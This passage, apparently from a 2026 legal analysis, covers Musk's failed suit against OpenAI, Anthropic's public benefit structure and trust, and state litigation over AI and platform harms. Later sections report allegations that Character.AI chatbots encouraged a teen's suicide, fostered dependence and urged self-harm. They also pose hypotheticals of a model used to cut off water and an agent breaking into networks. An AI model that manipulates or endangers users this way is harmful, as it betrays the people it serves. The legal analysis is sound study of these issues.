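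Musk said that he did not realise what had happened until Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion. OpenAI had strong evidence against this claim. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." His best answer was that nobody had told him how much the nonprofit had transferred to the subsidiary, or that investors' profits would have to pass $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the rest.

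On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known of OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021 (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Gonzalez Rogers said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict, adopted it as her own and dismissed the claims from the bench. She said a short written ruling would follow.

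The jurors answered only two of the eight questions on their form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). Some reports incorrectly said that the jury had cleared OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust. The table shows what the case settled.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Could Musk sue as a donor? | Yes, according to the judge in March 2025 and January 2026 |
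| Did his gifts create a charitable trust? | Not decided |
| Did OpenAI break the terms of a trust, or abandon its mission? | Not decided |
| Did Altman and Brockman enrich themselves unjustly? | Not decided |
| Did Microsoft knowingly help with a breach? | Not decided; the judge had found enough evidence for a trial |
| Did Musk sue in time? | No, according to the jury and the judge in May 2026 |

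### The appeal

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late July, International Business Times still reported only that he had promised to appeal. xAI had by then filed an appeal against OpenAI, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

Appeal judges rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, and what Musk knew in 2021 is a question of fact. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle on appeal for this reason. The fact that the jury was advisory might help him. An advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The appeal judges would therefore review Gonzalez Rogers's own findings,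 and might send the case back if she hadn't explained them properly.

An appeal would also be risky for other donors. Musk's case was dismissed because he sued too late, but OpenAI could defend that result on any ground it raised at trial, including that Musk never had standing. If the Ninth Circuit agreed that he lacked standing, its ruling would prevent donors like him from suing even if they sue on time.

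### A rival's lawsuit or an unenforceable mission

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, said the jury had found that Musk was "sitting on" his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor, Daily Journal reported. The dates fit Savitt's account, since Musk launched xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024. Musk was asking for as much as $150 billion, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit. But he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and xAI would have gained a lot from that.

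However, the jurors made no finding about Musk's motives, because they never reached OpenAI's argument that he had "unclean hands" for trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. A time limit is also a poor way to keep competitors from using charity law, since it would bar a sincere donor who hesitated for four years but allow a competitor who sued promptly.

The court dismissed Musk's claims as too late, which doesn't mean it approved of what the defendants did, and the judge's rulings on standing are good for donors. Musk, who called the result a "calendar technicality", therefore overstated its effect when he warned of a precedent for looting charities. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* made the more careful point that a verdict on a time limit is about timing, not purpose.

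For OpenAI's founding promises, though, the practical effect is close to what Musk's supporters fear. Other early donors would face the same three-year limit, and most of them could have read the same public announcements, so they are probably too late as well. That leaves the attorneys general and the people who run OpenAI, and the people who run it are unlikely to sue. A donor to a newer AI nonprofit could do better by putting a safety condition in a written gift agreement, with a right to regular reports and a right to sue. The reports would matter as much as the right to sue, because they would help the donor notice a breach in time to meet the deadline, though they would also leave less excuse for missing it.

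### Time limits for an attorney general

The three-year limit that defeated Musk would probably not bind California's attorney general. Section 12596 of the Government Code gives the attorney general ten years after a claim arises to sue a charity or its directors to enforce a charitable trust. On that basis, the attorney general could challenge the 2019 transfers until 2029. The longer period makes sense because the public shouldn't lose its rights when a donor knows about a transfer and doesn't sue in time.

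In Delaware, the Court of Chancery would be more likely to ask whether Jennings had delayed unreasonably and whether the delay had harmed OpenAI. The court usually uses the ordinary time limit as a guide in private cases, but it might be more lenient with an official acting for the public.

The 2025 agreements are a bigger obstacle for the attorneys general than the time limits on suing. OpenAI could argue that the attorneys general examined its history, accepted its new structure and let investors rely on their decision. Bonta could reopen the matter if OpenAI had withheld important facts, but otherwise OpenAI could use his promise not to object as a defence.

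Time limits matter much less to a claim about the safety of a new model. If the Foundation's directors breached their duties by approving a dangerous release next month, the time limit for suing over that breach would start then, no matter how long ago OpenAI first took investors' money.

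## Anthropic's trust and developers without a controlling charity

Most of OpenAI's safety commitments to the states exist because a charity controls the company. No charity controls any of its main American rivals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest. It is a PBC, like OpenAI's business, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company helps to choose its board. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling a record $81.3 billion of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its registration statement, first published on 26 October according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), sets out who controls the company.

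### Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations

A Delaware PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the board must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but the section doesn't rank the three. OpenAI has promised that its PBC's directors will consider only the mission on safety questions, whereas Anthropic's directors may also consider the cost of a delay.

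The duty is also easy to satisfy. A director meets it with a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Unless a director has a conflict, even a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty, so the company can excuse its directors from paying damages for it. (A company can choose a stricter rule in its certificate.)

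This protects directors whichever way they decide. A board can cite the public benefit to justify holding back a model for six months and losing a billion dollars in sales, or cite the interests of stockholders and the customers who wanted the model to justify releasing it.

Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's purpose is to benefit humanity, but people can't sue over that purpose merely because they are among its intended beneficiaries. The company must report to stockholders on its progress every two years, but it doesn't have to make the report public.

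A PBC can also amend its certificate and become an ordinary corporation, whereas a charity's assets stay dedicated to its purpose. Delaware's statute sets no special majority for this change, so the usual board and stockholder votes are enough unless the certificate requires more.

### Who could sue over an unsafe release

Section 367 allows plaintiffs to sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

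Anthropic's listing therefore greatly lowered the required holding. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two per cent of that is $22 billion, more than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists his holding at about 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the same price. Once the shares were listed, a holding of $2 million, or 24,097 shares at $83, was enough.

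Suppose Anthropic releases a model after its own tests show that it can take over the control systems of water plants. A month later, a criminal uses the model to cut off a town's water. The table shows who could claim that the directors broke their balancing duty.

| Possible plaintiff | Could it sue under section 365? |
|---|---|
| A family without water | No. The directors owe it no duty under the section, and it owns no shares. |
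| A pension fund that has held $50 million of shares since the listing | Yes. |
| 500 supporters of a safety group, each with $4,000 of shares bought before the release | Yes, if they sue together and the shares are still worth $2 million that day. |
| A safety group that bought $2 million of shares after the release | Probably not. Stockholders who sue on a company's behalf must generally have owned shares at the time of the decision. |
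| An attorney general | No. The section makes no exception for public officials. |

A state's own pension fund could qualify as an investor, though its trustees would normally decide whether to sue.

Even a plaintiff who qualifies would probably lose if the board had read the test results and discussed them. Most investors would have little reason to sue, because they profit from launches. A cautious fund might worry more about a disaster than a late product, since Anthropic has warned that it may be unable to insure itself against a catastrophic AI incident, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But if the fund sued on the company's behalf and won damages, the money would go to Anthropic, not the town. An order stopping the release would help the town more, but stockholders rarely learn of a failed test before a launch.

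The family could still sue for negligence or over a defective product. It would have to prove its own injury and who caused it, and Anthropic's mission would add little to the case.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges part of this problem, explaining that the public benefit corporation form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them directly accountable to it. Anthropic's solution was to let people with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors, and eventually most of them.

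The trust is a common-law "purpose trust" under Delaware law, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its trustees serve a purpose rather than particular people. The trust has five seats, and the sitting trustees choose new trustees in consultation with the company. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

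The trustees' power comes from a single Class T share, which pays no dividends and which they cannot sell. In 2023 it let them elect one of the company's five directors, with the number rising in stages to three. The board now has seven seats, and most reports of the listing attribute four of them to the trust.

The trust's formal majority depends on the fourth seat, which is less secure than the other three. The trust nominates that director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which predicts that the founders will control the committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, on the committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors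 there, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board, so the trust's majority has helped a founder gain a say over the fourth seat.

The founders also control the election of the other three directors. They hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, and four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the drafts of the registration statement and found that the share was a late addition and that the first draft left control with the trust.

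The 2023 terms entitle the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business, but the release of the water-plant model might not qualify, especially if managers approve it without a board vote. Even if the trustees heard about the release beforehand, they couldn't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Nothing in the published terms lets them halt a release, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order a halt. The trustees could replace their three directors with people who would vote to stop the release, but those three would still need a fourth vote.

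### Changing and enforcing the trust

Critics have long doubted that the trust could defy the stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, from AI Lab Watch, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic's registration statement addresses some of these points. After reading it, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

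The employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The staff who have pledged the most therefore have the most votes, and they may care more about the mission than ordinary investors do. But they also built the models whose release the trustees might want to delay.

The founders would lose their power if fewer than three of them remained, for 90 days in a row, in the company that holds the Class F share. A 450-day transition would then begin, after which Anthropic would cancel the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The trust would then matter much more, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic, though he considers it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone who isn't bound by its mission. The directors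 would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, which stockholders could enforce only under section 367.

If the trustees neglected their job, very few people could take them to court. Under the terms AI Lab Watch quoted, the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough. The trustees would therefore answer to people who may profit from the launch the trustees failed to question. These terms predate the founders' share, and Anthropic may have revised them since.

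Whether an attorney general can supervise the trust is unsettled. Attorneys general supervise charitable trusts, and a trust for the benefit of humanity sounds charitable. But Delaware also allows noncharitable purpose trusts, which the people named in the trust's terms can enforce. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to help the company combine profit with its mission, which weighs against charitable status because a charitable trust normally can't serve private profit. An attorney general could reply that the trustees gain nothing from the company's success, and that a judge should consider what they do and ignore the trust's label. No attorney general appears to have tested the argument in court.

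Winning it would give her much less power over Anthropic than California and Delaware have over OpenAI. She could ask a judge to replace a trustee who ignored the mission, but the trustees own no technology and have no say over individual releases.

The attorney general might have a clearer role in Anthropic's giving. The company has issued about 847 million shares, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, to a subsidiary set up for public benefit. If a charity ends up with that money, she can check how it is spent. But the shares carry no votes while the subsidiary holds them, so it can't use them to influence Anthropic as the OpenAI Foundation can influence OpenAI.

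### The case for the trust and the case against

Anthropic's best argument is that its governance structure keeps outside investors from forcing a launch. Those investors can't outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors. The company has also warned them that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its mission, so an investor who later sues over a costly delay will have had notice of that risk.

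Head Topics reported that Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when the public benefit gets expensive. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. The division of seats supports his view, because the trustees can make things difficult for managers who ignore a danger but need help from the founders' side to overrule them.

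Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard worry, conversely, that a mission's guardians may use their power badly. Their paper, described in Fortune (2026), is named after Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought with its owner, Unilever, over the brand's social mission. They argue that such guardians can hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. OpenAI's board came close to this in 2023, when removing Sam Altman nearly sent most of the staff to Microsoft. Anthropic's trustees have less power, so they are less likely to cause a similar crisis but also less useful in an emergency.

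### Google, Meta and xAI

Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are ordinary business corporations, so Delaware's PBC statute does not apply to them. Their directors may spend money on safety because accidents are bad for business, but they have no public mission to balance against profit. When stockholders sue such companies, it is usually about money or control. In 2026, according to The Legal 500, a plaintiff sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery to challenge a change to Meta's share structure that would preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. A stockholder who thought one of Meta's models was unsafe would have to argue that releasing it harmed Meta.

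Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. It reportedly gave up that status in 2024, a few months before Musk filed his federal suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. xAI now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted. SpaceX, also an ordinary corporation, sold shares to the public in June 2026.

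A state has to rely on laws that apply to any business when it acts against these companies. Delaware's attorney general can ask a judge to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but a judge would be at least as reluctant to dissolve Alphabet as Justice Cohen was to dissolve the National Rifle Association. Consumer-protection and public-nuisance law are more practical.

They apply to Anthropic as well. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If Anthropic then released a model that had failed a safety test, an attorney general could claim, without owning any shares, that this promise had misled customers. But Amodei promised only that the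 company would be confident, so the attorney general would need internal messages showing that the people who approved the release were not confident it was safe.

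## Earlier cases on false claims and unsafe design

A state can sue a company for making a false claim about its product without deciding how the product ought to work. Texas did this in 2024 against a company that sold AI software to hospitals. By 2026 New Mexico had persuaded a judge to order changes to Facebook and Instagram, and Kentucky was seeking an order on a chatbot's design. When a state challenges a product's design, the company can raise two federal defences that are much weaker against a claim of false advertising: the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for other people's content.

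### Pieces Technologies and its error rates

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, makes generative AI that summarises and drafts clinical notes. At least four Texas hospitals used it, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Such software can "hallucinate", or produce false or misleading text. The company advertised on its website that its rates of "critical" and "severe" hallucinations were both below 0.001% (1 in 100,000) (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

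Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces Technologies and announced a settlement in September 2024. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, his office alleged that the company's advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. This was an ordinary deception claim under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

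An error rate means little unless the company explains what it counted. Pieces had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If 1 summary in 100,000 contained a severe error, about 54 summaries would be affected. If the rate instead applied to individual statements, and each summary contained 30, there would be about 1,600 severe errors. A hospital would also want to know who decided which errors were severe.

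Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly disclose what its figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It also agreed to warn customers about known harmful uses of its products. The terms last five years, although Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could rescind them on request after one year. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its error rate was accurate and said the settlement was not financial.

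No judge ruled on Paxton's theory. The settlement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a signed promise that an attorney general accepts instead of suing. Other states can copy its terms but cannot cite it as a precedent. The settlement does not require Pieces to make the software more accurate, so a company with a poor error rate could comply by describing that rate honestly.

### The jury trial in New Mexico v. Meta

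In December 2023 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta, seeking to change the product itself. He alleged that the company told the public its platforms were safe while knowing that they helped adults to sexually exploit children, according to Tech Policy Press. His lawyers targeted Meta's own conduct "in designing and maintaining its products", as the state's Department of Justice put it in a briefing for legislators, and avoided blaming the company for what its users posted.

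Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the case in two. In March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors found both false or misleading statements and "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience. The finding of unconscionable practices is closer to a judgment on design, because a company can exploit a child without making a false statement.

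Biedscheid told the jurors to count violations by estimating how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The jurors estimated 37,500 users and found two violations for each, one for misrepresentation and one for unconscionable practices, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). At the maximum of $5,000 each, those 75,000 violations produced a penalty of $375 million. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 monthly teenage users.

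A separate New Mexico case about privacy shows how much the number of violations counted can affect a penalty. In September 2026, another jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection laws 43 million times, or about 20 times for every resident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). The maximum was again $5,000 per violation. Judge Francis Mathew said that state law justified a penalty of more than $219 billion but reduced it to $25 billion, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026). Meta had asked for a cap of $3.45 billion and plans to appeal.

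### The nuisance ruling and the design changes

In May 2026 Biedscheid heard the second part of the child-safety case himself, to decide whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reported Meta's argument that it had not interfered with a public right, such as access to air or water. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, saying that a judge may order the owner to stop the pollution but may not close the factory or interfere with what it makes.

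Biedscheid accepted the comparison with a polluting factory but still ruled against Meta. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, he treated the platforms as the factory, their content as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation that children suffered as the pollution. He found that this harm had become public because it had spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

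Some of the strongest evidence came from Meta's own files. In 2019 its staff found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. An expert for the state estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that scientific studies had not definitively established cause and effect, but Biedscheid thought the experts had considered too little of the evidence. He also held that Meta was liable even though TikTok, YouTube and others had contributed, because Meta was a substantial factor in the harm. He took this reasoning from a California case about lead paint.

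A nuisance must be unreasonable, and Biedscheid treated the 75,000 violations the jury found as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable. A state that first proves deception may therefore find it easier to challenge a product's design.

He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment. He limited the state expert's proposed 15-year plan to five years and reduced the amount because other companies shared the blame. The table shows his rulings on the state's other requests.

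| Subject | What he ordered | What he refused, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between adults and minors | Block messages from unconnected adults; stop recommending minors' accounts to them | A ban on encrypted messages on Facebook, because few local teenagers use it and encryption benefits others |
| Compulsive use | No notifications to minors at night or in school hours, with some exceptions; hidden "like" counts by default; a limit of 90 hours a month for minors | Changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, because of the federal defences and the harm to Meta's ability to compete |
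| Recommendation algorithm | No changes | All the state's requests, as too vague and probably contrary to the federal defences |
| Age checks | Proof of age from users whom Meta's systems predict to be under 13 | Stricter checks, because federal law limits the collection of children's data |
| AI chatbots | No romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors, and none with adults that involve minors | No request recorded as refused |
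| Oversight | Reports to the court and the state twice a year | An outside monitor, because the state gave no clear standard for one to apply |

A few weeks later, other states obtained through negotiation some of what Biedscheid had refused. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several other jurisdictions up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It also accepted an independent auditor and a limit of two hours a day for teenagers. Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* notes that the algorithm-driven feed remains the default. About 30% of the money depends on Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. New Mexico and Florida did not sign, according to ΑΝΑΤΟΛΗ's *ΗΠΑ*.

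Meta said it would appeal both the March verdict and the August order. Torrez expected the appeals to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). No appeal court appears to have ruled yet. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during an appeal.

Nuisance law will probably be a central issue. Meta argued early in the case that New Mexico's nuisance law does not cover legal products, Legal Newsline reported. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert objected in *Lessons from New Mexico* (2026) to states using nuisance law to have judges redesign services built around speech. Biedscheid partly shared this concern, writing that legislators or regulators should set the rules on features the whole industry uses, such as infinite scroll. That limit is sensible, but it leaves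 children with little protection from those features until they act.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is a chatbot service whose software writes its own replies in the voice of real or fictional characters, whereas Meta's platforms mostly show people what other users have written. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him to. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the company designed the app to make children emotionally dependent on it and released it without adequate safeguards.

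Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Families had sued over songs and games that they blamed for suicides, and judges had dismissed those claims partly because the works were protected speech. The company argued that conversations with a chatbot deserved the same treatment.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify. She did not rule out that the output could be speech, and she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

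Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Makers of defective products can be liable even if they were not careless, but this rule normally covers physical goods, not ideas. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, but a chatbot that tells a lonely teenager it loves him is harder to classify, because the company's design choices reach the user as words.

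Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. The case therefore never went to trial, and Conway's ruling remains a preliminary decision by one judge, which other courts may follow or ignore.

### Kentucky's suit and the bankruptcy

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies the same month. He asked the court to bar deceptive or unfair practices in the "creation, design, promotion, and distribution" of the chatbot and sought $2,000 per count, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). Coleman also alleges that the company misled parents about the risks and collected children's data without their consent, according to The State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves To Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*.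 He can base his case on how the company treated Kentucky's children in general, whereas Garcia had to connect the app to one boy's death. Florida and eight other states have sued over ChatGPT.

The company replied that it had gone further than the law required by removing open-ended chats for users under 18. The removal could weaken the case for an injunction, but it would not excuse earlier violations. In October 2026 Coleman filed an unredacted complaint describing chatbots that encouraged users to starve or cut themselves. The Straits Times noted that the circumstances of these chats were unclear. If investigators had provoked them, they would be weaker evidence at trial of what ordinary children saw.

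Character.AI was by then in bankruptcy. Jennings of Delaware joined more than 20 other attorneys general in asking that any sale of the company's assets protect children and users' private conversations, according to WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy does not usually stop a state from enforcing its consumer-protection law, but it makes penalties hard to collect, so the states may achieve more by imposing conditions on the buyer.

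### Section 230 and a model's own words

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta. Without this protection, a service would have to check every post or delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit.

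Whether Section 230 protects a company depends on what the plaintiff is complaining about. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. They said it had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. Snap had made the filter, so the parents' claim did not depend on anything another user had written. Nevada's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 2025 to features that allegedly kept children on TikTok. Biedscheid followed both decisions when he rejected Meta's defence, but he thought Section 230 could still limit what he ordered. That is one reason he did not order changes to the algorithm.

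He also relied on *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a dangerous challenge. A federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. This reasoning helps plaintiffs get past Section 230, but it also means a company can claim First Amendment protection for its recommendations.

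Section 230 may not protect developers of generative AI, because it does not shield a company from liability for content that the company was responsible for creating or developing "in whole or in part". A chatbot composes new sentences, so its developer appears to be at least partly responsible for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Their view carries some weight but does not bind judges, who interpret the text that Congress passed.

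The developers' best argument for protection under Section 230 is that a model learned from text other people wrote and answers a user's request, much as a search engine displays an extract from a website. This is convincing when a chatbot accurately quotes a page, but weak when it invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, because nobody else wrote that accusation. Character.AI could make a somewhat better argument, since its users create many of the characters and write their personalities. But Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, so she did not rule on it.

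Biedscheid restricted sexualised conversations with Meta's chatbots because Meta should have expected people to misuse the chatbots. He did not separately analyse whether Section 230 covered their replies, so his order also leaves that question unsettled. Meta could argue on appeal that he should have analysed it.

### When the First Amendment protects a company

States have the most freedom when they challenge marketing. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising, so a company like Pieces could not use it to defend a false error rate. The law is less clear about statements outside advertising. In the New Mexico privacy case, the state also relied on Meta's statements in interviews and earnings calls. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the suit an attempt "to impose a tax on speech", the Los Angeles Times reported. An AI developer could similarly argue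 that "we believe this model is safe" is an opinion on a disputed scientific question, but it would struggle to argue this about a claim to have run a test that never took place.

The strongest argument for protecting a model's output is that the First Amendment protects readers' right to receive information. The Supreme Court extended the amendment's protection to violent video games in 2011. If chatbots' answers had no protection, a state could punish a developer whose model criticised the governor. Developers also decide during training how a model should respond, and they can compare those decisions to a newspaper's editorial choices.

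Conway was not persuaded, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in a 2024 case about social media, asking whether a company is still expressing itself if it hands decisions about content to an AI tool. The answer may depend on which output is at issue. A developer that trains its model to refuse racist jokes has made a choice that resembles editing, but it probably never chose the particular words a chatbot sent Setzer.

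Even if output counts as speech, some kinds of speech, such as fraud, are unprotected. The law is less clear on dangerous advice. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable after readers of its mushroom guide ate poisonous mushrooms. The judges worried that liability would discourage publishers from sharing ideas. A developer would cite this case if its model gave someone deadly medical advice. A state could answer that the publisher had only printed another person's book, whereas the developer built the model and could have tested it.

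Biedscheid considered how closely each design feature was connected to content. Infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations determine which posts a user sees, so he declined to restrict them. Notifications can arrive when the app is closed, and hiding a "like" count leaves the post unchanged, so he restricted both. The distinction is workable but not always convincing. For example, a limit of 90 hours a month changes no post, but it prevents a teenager from reading any post after the ninetieth hour. Meta could challenge the limit on that ground, although its objection would look less sincere because it accepted a stricter limit elsewhere.

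His order on chatbots is harder to reconcile with this approach because it directly restricts what they can say. The state could defend the order by citing its interest in protecting children from sexual exploitation, but it would find a similar order about politics or religion harder to defend.

### What a state can demand of an AI developer

Suppose a developer advertises that its model refuses 99.9% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Following the Pieces settlement, an attorney general could demand to know what counted as a request, how many requests the company tested and who judged the answers, or insist that an outside auditor verify the figure. If the company knew users could easily get around the refusals, she could claim it misled customers by not saying so. She could also ask for a visible warning. Biedscheid criticised Meta for burying its safety information and ordered it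 to show links to that information on screen, at least once a week for minors.

If she wants to change the design, she should ask for something a judge can check. Biedscheid rejected requests he called "vague and aspirational", and a demand to "align the model better" would probably fail for the same reason. A requirement to record every action an AI agent takes during a security test would be much clearer, and would raise fewer First Amendment problems than a rule about what a chatbot may say. If the agent breaks into another company's network, Section 230 offers the developer little protection, because the state is not suing over something the developer published.

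An attorney general would find it much harder to prove the need for such an order before anyone is hurt. Biedscheid would act only against harm that was already happening or "highly probable". Under New Mexico's case law, a plaintiff who fears something "merely uncertain or contingent" may have to wait for the damage and then seek compensation. An attorney general who wanted to stop the release of a new model would therefore have a far better chance if an earlier version had already caused the same kind of harm.

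## The suits over ChatGPT by Florida and eight other states

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a civil suit on 1 June 2026. The state's prosecutors had read the chat logs of Phoenix Ikner, the suspected gunman in a shooting that killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Eight more states sued in October. Most of the claims are about what a chatbot tells its users. But the states have also asked judges to restrict how OpenAI develops new models, and it is not obvious that harm to users can justify such restrictions.

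### Florida's complaint

Uthmeier sued the OpenAI Foundation, the PBC, three other companies in the group and Sam Altman personally. He made no claim under charity law. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names the Foundation as a defendant because, as the parent, it sets OpenAI's safety policies.

A chief executive isn't automatically liable for what his company does, so Florida has to connect Altman to the conduct. It alleges that he personally chose ChatGPT's features and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OpenAI allegedly brought the launch forward to the day before a Google release and tested the model for one week instead of several months.

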